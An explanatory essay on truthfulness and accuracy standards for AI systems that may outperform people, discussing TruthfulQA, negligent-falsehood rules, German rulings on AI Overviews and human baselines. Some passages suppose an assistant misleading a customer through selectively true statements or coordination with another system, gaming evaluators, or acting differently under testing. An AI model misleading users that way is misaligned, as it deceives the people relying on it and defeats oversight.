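# Truthfulness standards for AI systems meant to be more reliable than people

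## Truthfulness, reliability and what it means to exceed people

A truthfulness standard for an AI system is a rule about how often its statements may be false, how serious the errors may be, and what warning has to come with them. Such a rule is fairly easy to apply while people know more than the system, because they can catch its mistakes. It gets harder once the system makes fewer mistakes than the people who use it and would have to catch them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are already more reliable than many of their users on many factual questions.

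### Truthful, honest, accurate, calibrated

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacist how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. The usual maximum is 4 grams, and too much can destroy the liver. The pharmacist misremembers and says "6 grams". Her answer fails on truthfulness, which concerns only whether statements are true. She has still been honest, because honesty means saying only what one believes and not trying to create false beliefs. A pharmacist who remembers the correct limit but says "6 grams" out of malice fails on both counts.

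Now suppose she replies, "I think it's 6 grams, but I'm only about 60% sure, so check the packet." The guess is still wrong and doesn't improve her accuracy, the share of all questions she answers correctly, but she has warned the customer. Nobody can tell from one reply whether 60% was the right number to state. Over many replies, she is well calibrated if about 60% of the answers she gives at that level of confidence are correct, and overconfident if only 30% are, however modest she sounds. She could also abstain by saying "I don't know", which avoids a false answer but doesn't count as a correct one.

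Replies from a language model can be sorted in the same way, except that honesty is much harder to establish. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) pointed out in *TruthfulQA* that researchers had no systematic way to decide whether a model "knows" an answer that it does not give, so they scored statements rather than intentions. They counted an answer as truthful if it avoided asserting anything false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful but not useful, so they also scored whether answers were informative. Other writers group such properties together. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts factual correctness, the avoidance of misleading statements and the honest volunteering of uncertainty under one heading, "factuality and truthfulness", although a system can do well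 on one of these and badly on another.

AI systems make false statements because of how developers build them. A language model is first trained to predict text. It guesses each next fragment of an enormous number of passages, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the right guesses more likely. Often the model can't be sure what comes next. After "I went out with my friend Mr.", an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the best guess is a common surname. When asked for an obscure person's birthday, the finished model may produce a date in the same way, as fluently as it would give Napoleon's. A plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. Developers then train the model further, a stage called post-training, partly to reduce such errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues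 (2025) argue that the errors persist because the tests developers aim for reward guessing. They also give a statistical theory on which some errors would arise even if the training text contained no errors.

Those tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with an answer key that a person or another program uses to mark each model's replies. If people take the same test, their score is a human baseline, and we can check whether a model exceeds it.

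### Several ways to be more reliable than people

What it means for an AI system to be more reliable than people depends on which people it is compared with and on what one counts. In an invented example, a member of the public answers 1,000 questions about doses from memory and gets 400 wrong. A busy pharmacist, also working from memory, gets 50 wrong, but the same pharmacist gets 5 wrong with a reference book and no customers waiting. A system that gets 30 wrong is more reliable than the member of the public and the busy pharmacist, but it makes six times as many mistakes as the pharmacist with the book.

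A system can have a lower error rate than a person and still be worse to rely on, because an error count doesn't reflect how serious each error is or whether someone recognises that they might be wrong. Suppose a busy pharmacist makes 50 errors where the system makes 30. If each of hers is out by half a tablet, while three of the system's are tenfold overdoses, she is the safer choice. Suppose also that she felt unsure about 40 of her 50 wrong answers and would have looked them up before handing anything over, while the system gave all 30 of its wrong answers as confidently as its correct ones. Ten of her errors would then reach a patient without warning, compared with 30 of the system's.

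Public claims seldom separate these meanings. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), companies that release models often publish benchmark scores beside human baselines in a way that suggests parity with average college graduates or with experts in the field. Those are very different standards, and a fair comparison would also have to specify how much time and which tools the people had.

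Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a question about hallucination at a press briefing on 22 May 2025, during the company's first developer conference in San Francisco. His answer was more careful than the headlines about it. He said "It really depends on how you measure it", that he suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", and that they hallucinate "in more surprising ways". TechCrunch reported the answer, and Gülen's *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (2025), Madhyamam's *AI hallucinates less than humans despite persistent challenges* and Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) all credit it as their source. The headlines used the second of his three points, and Madhyamam's left out both "suspect" and "probably".

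The middle part is about the rate of errors and the last part is about their kind, and either could be true without the other. Kalai and colleagues give a good example of a surprising error from the same month. They asked models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Meta AI and Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Almost no literate adult would get this wrong, yet models of that generation could pass professional exams that most adults would fail.

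People usually assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do easier related ones. They expect a person who can explain a drug's chemistry to be able to read its label, for example. That inference is unsafe with a language model, which matters to anyone who relies on its answers. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* argues that some safeguards against human mistakes also work for AI, but that others have to be new, such as asking the same question repeatedly in slightly different words, which a person would not tolerate.

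### TruthfulQA and the limits of imitation

The best-known early attempt to measure models and people on the same scale was the TruthfulQA benchmark of 2021. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. For example, the model GPT-3 wrongly answered that you may develop arthritis if you crack your knuckles a lot. The researchers judged answers by the literal truth about the world, so a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counted as false.

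Human performance was 94%, and the best model, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, scored 58%. The human figure came from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Another outside checker, who had to pick the true answer from a pair, disagreed with the answer key on 7% of a sample of 100. Lin and colleagues suspected that both people had made some mistakes, but part of the participant's missing 6% may equally be due to faults in the key. A model that scored 97% would therefore have shown closer agreement with the key than the participant did, which isn't enough to show that it was more truthful than people.

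Before GPT-3 scored 58%, the authors had tested draft questions on it and discarded those it consistently got right. This left 437 questions, and they wrote the other 380 using what they had learned. They did not filter the questions against the human participant in this way. The 36-point gap is evidence of a weakness in GPT-3, but it is a poor measure of how often GPT-3 was wrong on ordinary questions.

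Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better, as they do on most tests, when one to three words in each question were changed to turn it into plain trivia. So the form of the questions probably did not cause the worse results.

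Lin and colleagues begin their explanation with two sources of error. Some falsehoods occur because the model has learned its training text badly, as when GPT-3 gave 1241 × 123 as 14812 instead of 152,643. More capacity and more data should reduce these errors. Lin and colleagues call the second kind imitative falsehoods. If people often write a falsehood, a model that predicts human writing accurately will reproduce it.

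A perfect imitator that draws its answers in proportion to how often they appear in the text is wrong as often as a writer picked at random. If it always gives the most likely answer instead, as in Lin and colleagues' main experiments, its accuracy depends on how the errors are spread. For example, if 70% of pages give the paracetamol limit as 4 grams and the other 30% scatter over a dozen wrong figures, the imitator is always right and beats the average writer. But if 60% of pages about broken mirrors repeat the superstition, the imitator is always wrong, while the average writer is wrong only 60% of the time. Imitation can therefore average out mistakes that people make separately, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them share, because nothing in the training objective favours the true answer over the common one.

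An AI system needs something besides imitation of people to correct the errors that people share. Lin and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on examples of truthful answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and retrieval from reliable sources.

### What has happened to the test since

*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported that by January 2025 the most capable models often got the highest scores, and that the strongest one tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to a human baseline. The human comparison was uncertain because nobody had given people the new two-choice version of the test. At the same level of general capability, models with post-training did substantially better than models without it, as the imitation argument predicts.

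The finding that even models without post-training now seemed to improve with size fits that argument less well. Larger models may be better at inferring from the prompt that careful, encyclopaedia-like text should follow, and so imitate better writers. Alternatively, the questions and their answers, which have been available since 2021, may have got into the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* lists the usual routes for such contamination, including copied benchmark files and blog posts that discuss the questions, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that it has happened to TruthfulQA.

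The multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, which many researchers use because they are easy to mark, had a separate flaw in that the answer options could give away the correct one. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules, such as choosing the odd one out, could in theory reach 79.6% on the original version with the question hidden. The benchmark was revised in response to offer only two choices, but this did not fix the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak et al., 2025) found that models can often answer popular multiple-choice tests without the questions, and that a small model trained on the answer options alone reached 83% on the revised TruthfulQA.

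Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then used no language model. They fitted a simple statistical classifier to six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations. It picked out true answers 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Negation contributed most to this result: 25% of the true answers open with one, against 6% of the false ones, according to the paper's project page. This is partly natural in a test about misconceptions, where the truth is often "No, it doesn't". Still, a model's score on this version may partly reflect the style of the answers. Namjoo and colleagues cut the 790 pairs to 476 in which surface features reveal almost nothing about which answer is true, and models kept nearly the same ranking on the shorter test. The old scores may therefore still rank models roughly, but they are a poor guide to how truthful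 any one model is.

Opinions differ on how much TruthfulQA still matters. Namjoo and colleagues call it the de facto standard and point to the many testing suites that include it. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported that it had failed to gain widespread adoption. Both could be right if researchers run it but leading developers do not report it. The 2026 edition turns to newer tests such as AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 knowledge questions from the firm Artificial Analysis. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. The rate ranged from 22% to 94% across 26 models. It measures whether a system holds back when it does not know the answer, which TruthfulQA's scores of 94% and 58% barely reflect.

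No single human score can mark when a system becomes reliable enough. That leaves three questions. What standard should a system meet once it makes fewer errors than its users? How can anyone test whether it meets that standard if the people who write the answer key may be wrong? And when is someone justified in believing an answer they cannot check?

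## What accuracy standard should apply to an AI that outperforms people

The simplest accuracy standard requires an AI system to do at least as well as a chosen group of people. In the invented example of 1,000 questions about doses, the pass mark could be the score of the member of the public, the busy pharmacist or the pharmacist with a reference book. Two other standards don't compare the system with people. One forbids false statements that the system should have recognised as likely to be false, and the other requires the lowest expected harm.

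### Pass marks taken from people

A system that only has to match the average person can get 400 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so that standard rules out very little. It even allows the system to repeat every misconception that most people hold. The best argument for the standard is that people who have nobody better to ask, and would otherwise guess, gain from a system that makes 300 errors, provided they trust it no more than it deserves.

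To match the competent professional, a system must make no more than 50 errors. The system in the example makes 30, so it passes, and a patient who consults it instead of the busy pharmacist is better off on average. But the standard does not become stricter as the technology improves. The developer could replace this system with a cheaper one that makes 49 errors and still comply, although the extra 19 errors were avoidable.

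The best available human process, the pharmacist with the book, makes 5 errors. Requiring the system to match that accuracy would forbid it even for people whose only alternative is their own memory. If 1,000 such people each had one question, about 400 would get a wrong answer without the system, compared with 30 with it. The standard suits a hospital better, because a hospital already has the pharmacist and the book and would lose accuracy by switching to the system. But once AI does better than every human process on a subject, a system can meet this standard and still make mistakes that other AI systems would have avoided.

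### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging an AI system's accuracy by what AI systems of its time can do. The proposed standard forbids negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. It permits mistakes that none of those systems could have caught.

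"Truthful AI" (Evans et al., 2021) gives two reasons for treating AI differently from people. First, the usual checks on human lying work badly on software. Law and custom often punish a lie partly because the speaker meant to deceive, and employees hold back from fraud partly because they may be personally liable. It is unclear whether an AI system means anything by what it says, and no court can hold it to account as it would an employee. Second, high standards would have fewer drawbacks for AI. AI systems could plausibly meet them more consistently than people, evaluators could monitor them more closely and automate much of the checking, and few people would defend an AI system's right to lie as they would a person's.

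Like TruthfulQA, the standard measures whether a system's statements are true, not whether the system believes them. Requiring only honesty would leave a loophole. If training rewards a system for making a false sales claim and penalises it for contradicting its own beliefs, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the claim.

To decide whether a statement is a negligent falsehood, evaluators first ask whether it was unacceptably likely to be false, given everything they know when they judge it. The acceptable likelihood depends on the setting and on how confidently the system spoke. A claim with a 60% chance of being true can still fail if the system presented it as certain. The evaluators then ask whether an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time, given the information it had or that its developer should have given it. They don't consider why the system made the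 statement. They also ignore how capable that particular system was, because otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak one.

Evans and colleagues suggested judging whether an AI's false claim is negligent by comparing it with what other AI systems would have said in the same position. In their example, a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the part called UVB. The claim was negligent if nearly every comparable system would have been more accurate or said "I don't know". The comparison is unreliable if every seller's system has the same incentive to exaggerate.

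They therefore also described a scoring method. Evaluators give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and a set of benchmark AI systems learns to predict those scores. A statement is negligent if both the evaluators' score and the benchmark systems' prediction fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a claim that evaluators score at 0.05 and the benchmark systems predict at 0.2 would be negligent. If the benchmark systems predicted 0.6, the claim would be false but excusable, because AI systems at the time could not recognize it as false.

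Either method makes the standard rise over time. Suppose other systems would have caught 20 of the 30 errors about doses. Those 20 breach the standard even though the system is more accurate than the busy pharmacist, and the other 10 do not. As better systems replace the ones used for comparison, some of those 10 would count as negligent too.

Comparing AI systems only with each other can also make the standard too lenient. The models that miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" might all have passed such a comparison. A sensible regulator would therefore still require AI systems to be no less accurate than people, at least on tasks that people find easy.

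Penalties would rise steeply with the size of the falsehood. Evans and colleagues offered a formula for scoring a whole system, in which each falsehood has a weight of (1 − accuracy)^a and evaluators choose a. With a = 1, two half-true claims (accuracy 0.5) count as much as one plain falsehood (accuracy 0), while with a = 3, it takes eight half-true claims to count as much.

A system can usually avoid a penalty by declining to answer or admitting doubt, and an explicit confidence threshold would make clear when it should. On disputed questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, evaluators could penalise only overconfident claims. Even "It seems to me that the Earth is flat" would pass if the system added that almost every scientist disagrees. This standard would allow unpopular views that may turn out to be right. It could also lead systems to add caveats to every answer, although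 Evans and colleagues expected users to find that irritating and prefer systems that hedge less.

### Who would judge, and who would control the judges

Certifiers would test a system against the standard before its release, and adjudicators would apply it to statements challenged afterwards. Evans and colleagues left open whether industry or government should set up these bodies. The judging might be done by a panel of experts, through an open process like Wikipedia or a prediction market, or by people working with AI.

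Certification is difficult partly because a good system seldom makes negligent errors. If it makes one in every 1,000 answers, testers would need several thousand realistic questions to estimate the rate, and they would have to automate much of the work. The system might behave differently with automated testers than with customers, and a company might release a different system from the one it submitted. Adjudicators avoid these problems by judging real conversations, but they depend on somebody noticing a wrong answer. A cheap automated check could keep costs down by settling most complaints and sending doubtful ones to expert panels or juries, which would have time to publish their reasons.

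Both jobs get harder as AI improves. When a system understands a subject better than its evaluators do, they can penalise claims they can't confirm, but users then lose the benefit of its knowledge. If they accept such claims, the system can make false ones without penalty. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts still outperformed AI on almost all questions. They expected this to change, and thought evaluators would then have to rely on AI supervisors or on checks of how developers had trained a system.

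Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture a body that decides what counts as false and use it for censorship or propaganda. Even without capture, the body could entrench a mistaken consensus, since AI systems would learn not to contradict that consensus. As safeguards, Evans and colleagues propose punishing only egregious falsehoods, letting systems put forward unconventional views with suitable caveats, not giving past judgements too much weight, and not applying the rules to human speech.

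Those safeguards may not be enough, because governments and companies have strong reasons to want control over what AI systems may say, and nothing ensures that it goes to whoever cares most about the truth. Public pressure could also distort the standard. If 95% of people held a comforting false belief and hated to hear it questioned, a developer whose system contradicted them would face an outcry, and so would the evaluators who backed it. Developers have reason to avoid that. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for instance, listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims. If evaluators gave in to the pressure and also required systems to be consistent, the systems would have to misstate other facts to fit the false belief.

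The narrow scope looks like the most useful of the proposed safeguards, because a body that can punish only plain and severe falsehoods has less power to censor than one that rules on every disputed question.

### Misleading people with true statements

Evaluators can check a statement only against what people have been able to find out. A certificate of truthfulness therefore measures something closer to credibility than to truth, meaning how rarely a system makes statements that evaluators recognise as badly wrong. Training a system to score well on credibility will mostly make it more accurate. But the system will also score better if it repeats mistakes the evaluators share or persuades evaluators who are easily swayed.

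A system can also mislead people while every statement it makes is true. Suppose a customer asks a drug company's assistant whether a painkiller is safe to take with her blood thinner. The assistant could reply that thousands of people take both every day, which may be true, but she will probably hear it as a yes. Or it could give her several true facts that would likely lead her to a false conclusion. It could even let another company's system supply one of those facts, so that neither system alone would have misled her.

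An assistant can also mislead by expressing too much doubt. If a well-informed assistant replies that it has no idea whether the combination is dangerous, she may conclude that the evidence is unclear when it is overwhelming. This is a problem for Evans and colleagues' view that lower confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent.

If an AI system does its task better when it misleads people, a ban on negligent falsehoods might lead it to mislead them in ways the ban does not cover. Users who know the system is certified may also be less wary of it. They could end up worse off than before if plain lies were the manipulation they could spot most easily.

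Evans and colleagues knew that their standard was narrow. They wanted AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but thought this requirement was too vague to enforce. They propose asking follow-up questions, a technique they call truthfulness amplification. The customer could ask whether she would change her mind after a day of her own research, or whether an independent auditor would call the answer misleading. The assistant would then have to admit the problem, raise suspicion by refusing to answer, or state a plain falsehood that an adjudicator could punish.

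This works only if someone asks. The customer may not suspect anything, and a system with a lot of information about her may be able to predict whether she will check. But professional testers could ask such questions on everyone's behalf before a system is released. After release, even rare detection might deter deception if the penalty were high enough. If one deception in 200 comes to light, a penalty of more than 200 times the gain makes deception unprofitable on average.

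A ban on negligent falsehoods is worth having as a minimum standard because it removes the most obvious lies and makes follow-up questions somewhat more useful. But regulators would be wrong to present a certificate of compliance as proof that a system never misleads.

### Weighing the harm

The lowest-expected-harm standard judges a system by the chance of each error multiplied by the damage it would do. It allows a system to make many errors about film trivia but forbids one whose rare errors are fatal. Taken literally, it also permits a comforting lie whenever the truth would do more damage.

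Evans and colleagues rejected a rule against damaging falsehoods as a starting point. An adjudicator would have to trace what happened long after the statement, which is slow and expensive. The adjudicator would also miss people who never realised they had been deceived.

Ignoring harm is also a problem, because a penalty based only on the size of a falsehood can lead developers to make a system more harmful. Suppose a system sometimes gives the daily limit for paracetamol as 6 grams and sometimes as 600. The second figure is far more wrong, but so absurd that hardly anyone would act on it. Suppose also that each error occurs once in 1,000 answers and that both do equal harm on average. The penalty is four times as high for "600", and the developer can halve the rate of either error only by doubling the rate of the other. The developer gets the lowest total penalty by halving the absurd error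 and doubling the plausible one. For every 1,000 answers, penalties then fall from 5 units to 4, while the expected number of errors rises from 2 to 2.5 and the harm rises by 25%.

A fixed penalty also doesn't vary with motive, so a company pays as much for a mistake that gains it nothing as for a lie that earns it millions. A penalty high enough to deter the lie may make most AI products unprofitable.

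Regulators could partly avoid this problem by estimating harm in advance for whole fields, so that nobody has to trace the effects of each statement. Evans and colleagues allow for this, since they expect stricter standards for legal information than for advice about what to watch on television. The estimates would be rough, but regulators could use them to apply the strictest rules where errors do the most damage.

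### Errors that arrive together

Expected harm also depends on how many people an error reaches at once. If 1,000 clients each ask their own adviser the same question, and each adviser errs independently on 5% of questions, the advisers will typically mislead about 50 clients, and rarely fewer than 35 or more than 65. If the clients instead ask one AI system that errs on 1% of questions and gives everyone the same answer, it misleads nobody on 99 questions out of 100 and all 1,000 clients on the other. The average falls from 50 misled clients per question to 10.

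If the question is about each client's own tax return, the losses add up, and the AI system does a fifth as much harm as the advisers. Other harms grow faster than the number of people misled. A bank can cope when 50 customers wrongly believe that it is failing, but perhaps not when 1,000 do and all try to withdraw their money at once. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number misled. The advisers mislead 50 people per question, which causes about 2,500 units of harm. The AI system misleads all 1,000 people on one question in 100, which causes 1,000,000 units each time, or an average of 10,000 per question. That is four times as much harm as the advisers cause. To do no more harm than they do, the AI system could err on only about one question in 400.

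Shared errors are also harder to notice. A client who doubts one adviser can ask another, who will get the same question wrong only 5% of the time, but a client of an AI system learns nothing by checking with a friend who used the same system. Once somebody finds the error, though, the developer may be able to correct it for everyone at once, which is impossible with 50 advisers who don't know that they are wrong.

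Real cases lie between these two, because AI systems can answer the same question differently for different users, and human advisers who learned from the same textbook share some of its mistakes. Still, the example is a reason to ask for a lower error rate from a system with millions of users than from a single adviser, at least where harms compound. It is also a reason to want several independent systems. Certification could reduce that independence, because if every developer trained its system to satisfy the same evaluators, a mistake by the evaluators would reach the users of every system.

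### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is more about honesty than error rates. The version of 29 October 2026 makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model could meet that definition and still often be wrong, as long as it reported its uncertainty faithfully.

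The same document covers what a model should do when it knows better than the person it is helping. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, as models get smarter, they need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. But the company also warns, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but the decision stays with the user. This is hard to reconcile with the most literal version of the lowest-harm standard, which would let a model hide or distort a fact because it predicted that the user would be better off not knowing.

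Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue. Rules are easier for outsiders to test, but character may be a better guide in cases nobody foresaw. Neither approach guarantees that a model will behave as intended. When OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec, it found improvements in areas including honesty and transparency, but the later GPT-5 models still scored only in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance.

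Developers have more reason than regulators to aim for honesty. They choose the training methods and can examine a model's internal workings, so they have some evidence about whether its statements match what it has learned. An outside evaluator usually sees only the statements, which is why Evans and colleagues based their standard on truth rather than honesty.

### What German courts have required

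German courts have begun to decide who answers for a false statement by an AI system, although no accuracy standard has been agreed. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with the links in a search. When someone typed in the name of a Munich publishing house, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and connected the publisher with subscription traps and frequent changes of name. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that the court found the system had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies. The first source cited in the overview was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

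Under earlier case law, search engines have to act only after someone tells them of an obvious violation, because they only point to what other people have written. The Munich judges held that this protection did not cover the overview, which presented the results in its own words and order and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms behind it, so the judges treated the claims as Google's own. They ordered the company to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

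Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. LG München I replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because some people read only the front page. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

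The ruling is stricter than a ban on negligent falsehoods in one respect, because an order to stop under German law does not require fault. But the overview would probably have violated such a ban too. The judges pointed out that Google could have compared the text with its source pages, which would have shown that the central claims had no support. They did not decide whether the duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publisher had complained on 2 February. According to the publisher, a search eight days later still produced much the same claims. The law firm Grünecker suggests in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that this duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than whose statement the overview was, because the judges did not limit the duty to obvious violations.

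Other German courts have reached similar results under different laws. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, lists a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle under competition law, a Hamburg decision about a chatbot's fabrication, and a Hamm decision based on unfair competition. Vetrugno calls this convergence, but that overstates how much the courts agree. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the search company's own commercial statements. According to Grünecker, the court reasoned that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The Munich and Berlin rulings are compatible, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, not damage to a company's reputation, but they rest on different views of how people read an AI answer.

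None of the Munich court's reasons for holding Google responsible depended on how often AI Overviews are right. A company that an overview falsely links to fraud suffers the same damage whether the system errs once in 100 answers or once in a million. Reputation law protects the people and companies that a statement is about, so even a system far more accurate than any newspaper would need a way to correct individual errors. The same law offers little to a user who acts on a wrong dose given in an AI answer.

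In June 2026, Google was preparing to appeal. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google repeated in a statement that "people can dig deeper and verify". That defence weakens as AI answers improve, because people have less reason to verify a source that is nearly always right. The court in Hamm has allowed an appeal, so Germany's Federal Court of Justice may have to decide how much weight the defence deserves.

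## Comparing AI errors with human errors

To tell whether an AI system makes fewer mistakes than people, researchers have to count the mistakes of both. In July 2026 the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Anders Sandberg discussed studies of errors in AI search, and asked whether those studies had measured human error on the same task. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether users gain or lose by switching from an ordinary search engine to an AI one.

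A fair test gives people and the system the same questions, the same time and tools, and the same right to abstain. Abstention alone can reverse the result. In the invented example, the busy pharmacist makes fewer errors than the system if she may decline questions she is unsure about. Testers should also state how expert the people are and recruit enough of them that one unusual person can't decide the outcome. TruthfulQA's human score of 94% came from a single participant. Testers should also give dangerous errors more weight than trivial ones, or at least count them separately.

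Testing AI systems and people under equal conditions is a good way to compare their abilities. But a hospital choosing between a system and a pharmacist needs to compare them under the conditions they would work in. The pharmacist would have her reference book and her interruptions, and the system would have whatever sources and checks the hospital gave it.

### How researchers have measured people

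Many published comparisons have fallen well short of this. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that AI systems had surpassed people at understanding language. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the leading systems beat the human score on six. But on almost every task, the systems answered the whole test while people answered only a sample of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test, and scored 89%. One of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the human score is about 6 points either way, so the system's lead could easily be chance.

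The people may not have tried very hard either. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. On one task, for which the pay is unknown, people had only two options and still got 18.2% wrong. The answer keys also contained mistakes. One key gave "true" when asked whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, although the accompanying passage described shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. A careful reader would lose a point on that question, while a system that has learned the habits of the people who wrote the key may gain one.

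Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had good evidence for or against superhuman performance. Language models have improved enormously since then, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes them as exceeding average human accuracy on many benchmarks. Measurement of human performance has improved much less. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Of these, 52 reported no human score, another 28 gave a score but not the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit.

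Kang and colleagues then tested how much such details matter, using 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. Participants got 66.9% right when they saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, and 81% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only 6 beat the second, so a developer could make more models appear "superhuman" by testing people under the first conditions.

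People can do better than even 81%. One of the ten benchmarks, V*, asks about small details in large images, and its published human score is 98.95%. The participants in HumanVQA got at most 60.6% on its questions, where guessing would have given 50%. They saw each image at a fixed size, and some of the details may have been too small to make out. A model that beat them on those questions may have done so because it had access to more detail, rather than because it understood the images better.

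No viewing protocol can fix contamination either. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* points out that contamination makes a model's score hard to compare with a person's first attempt.

Better reporting would at least let readers spot these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and how the human test differed from the model's. Testers in other fields could adopt the same list with little extra work. Declerck and colleagues also wanted testers to publish each person's answers, so that later researchers could rescore them or compare the best and worst participants. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) reports that such open data, with details about the participants,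 remain unusual.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

A randomized trial in Swedish breast screening provides a much stronger comparison. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

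Random assignment meant that neither group of radiologists had harder cases on average, and both groups worked in real screening, not in a laboratory. The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round. They therefore didn't need a panel of experts to supply the right answers.

Radiologists detected 80.5% of the cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Both groups cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. Because the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists without it, it does not show how well the AI would do by itself.

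Nobody yet knows how much patients benefit from the rise in the detection rate from 73.8% to 80.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Interval cancers came to 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, so the detection rate with AI is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some of them might never have caused any harm. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

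Whether an AI system is more accurate than people depends on which human process it is compared with. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that in Danish screening between 2014 and 2018, the first radiologist to read a mammogram detected 63.7% of cancers, while two radiologists with a procedure for settling disagreements detected 73.9%. A program that detected 70% with the same number of false alarms would do better than one radiologist but worse than two.

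The human baseline also depends on whether radiologists are doing their normal job. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports on 758 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, that radiologists had already assessed in ordinary screening. They had detected 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. When radiologists read the same images for the study, they detected 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Radiologists are probably quicker to suspect cancer when half the images show it than when fewer than one in 100 do. A laboratory baseline can therefore overstate how many cancers radiologists detect in practice and understate how many healthy women they clear.

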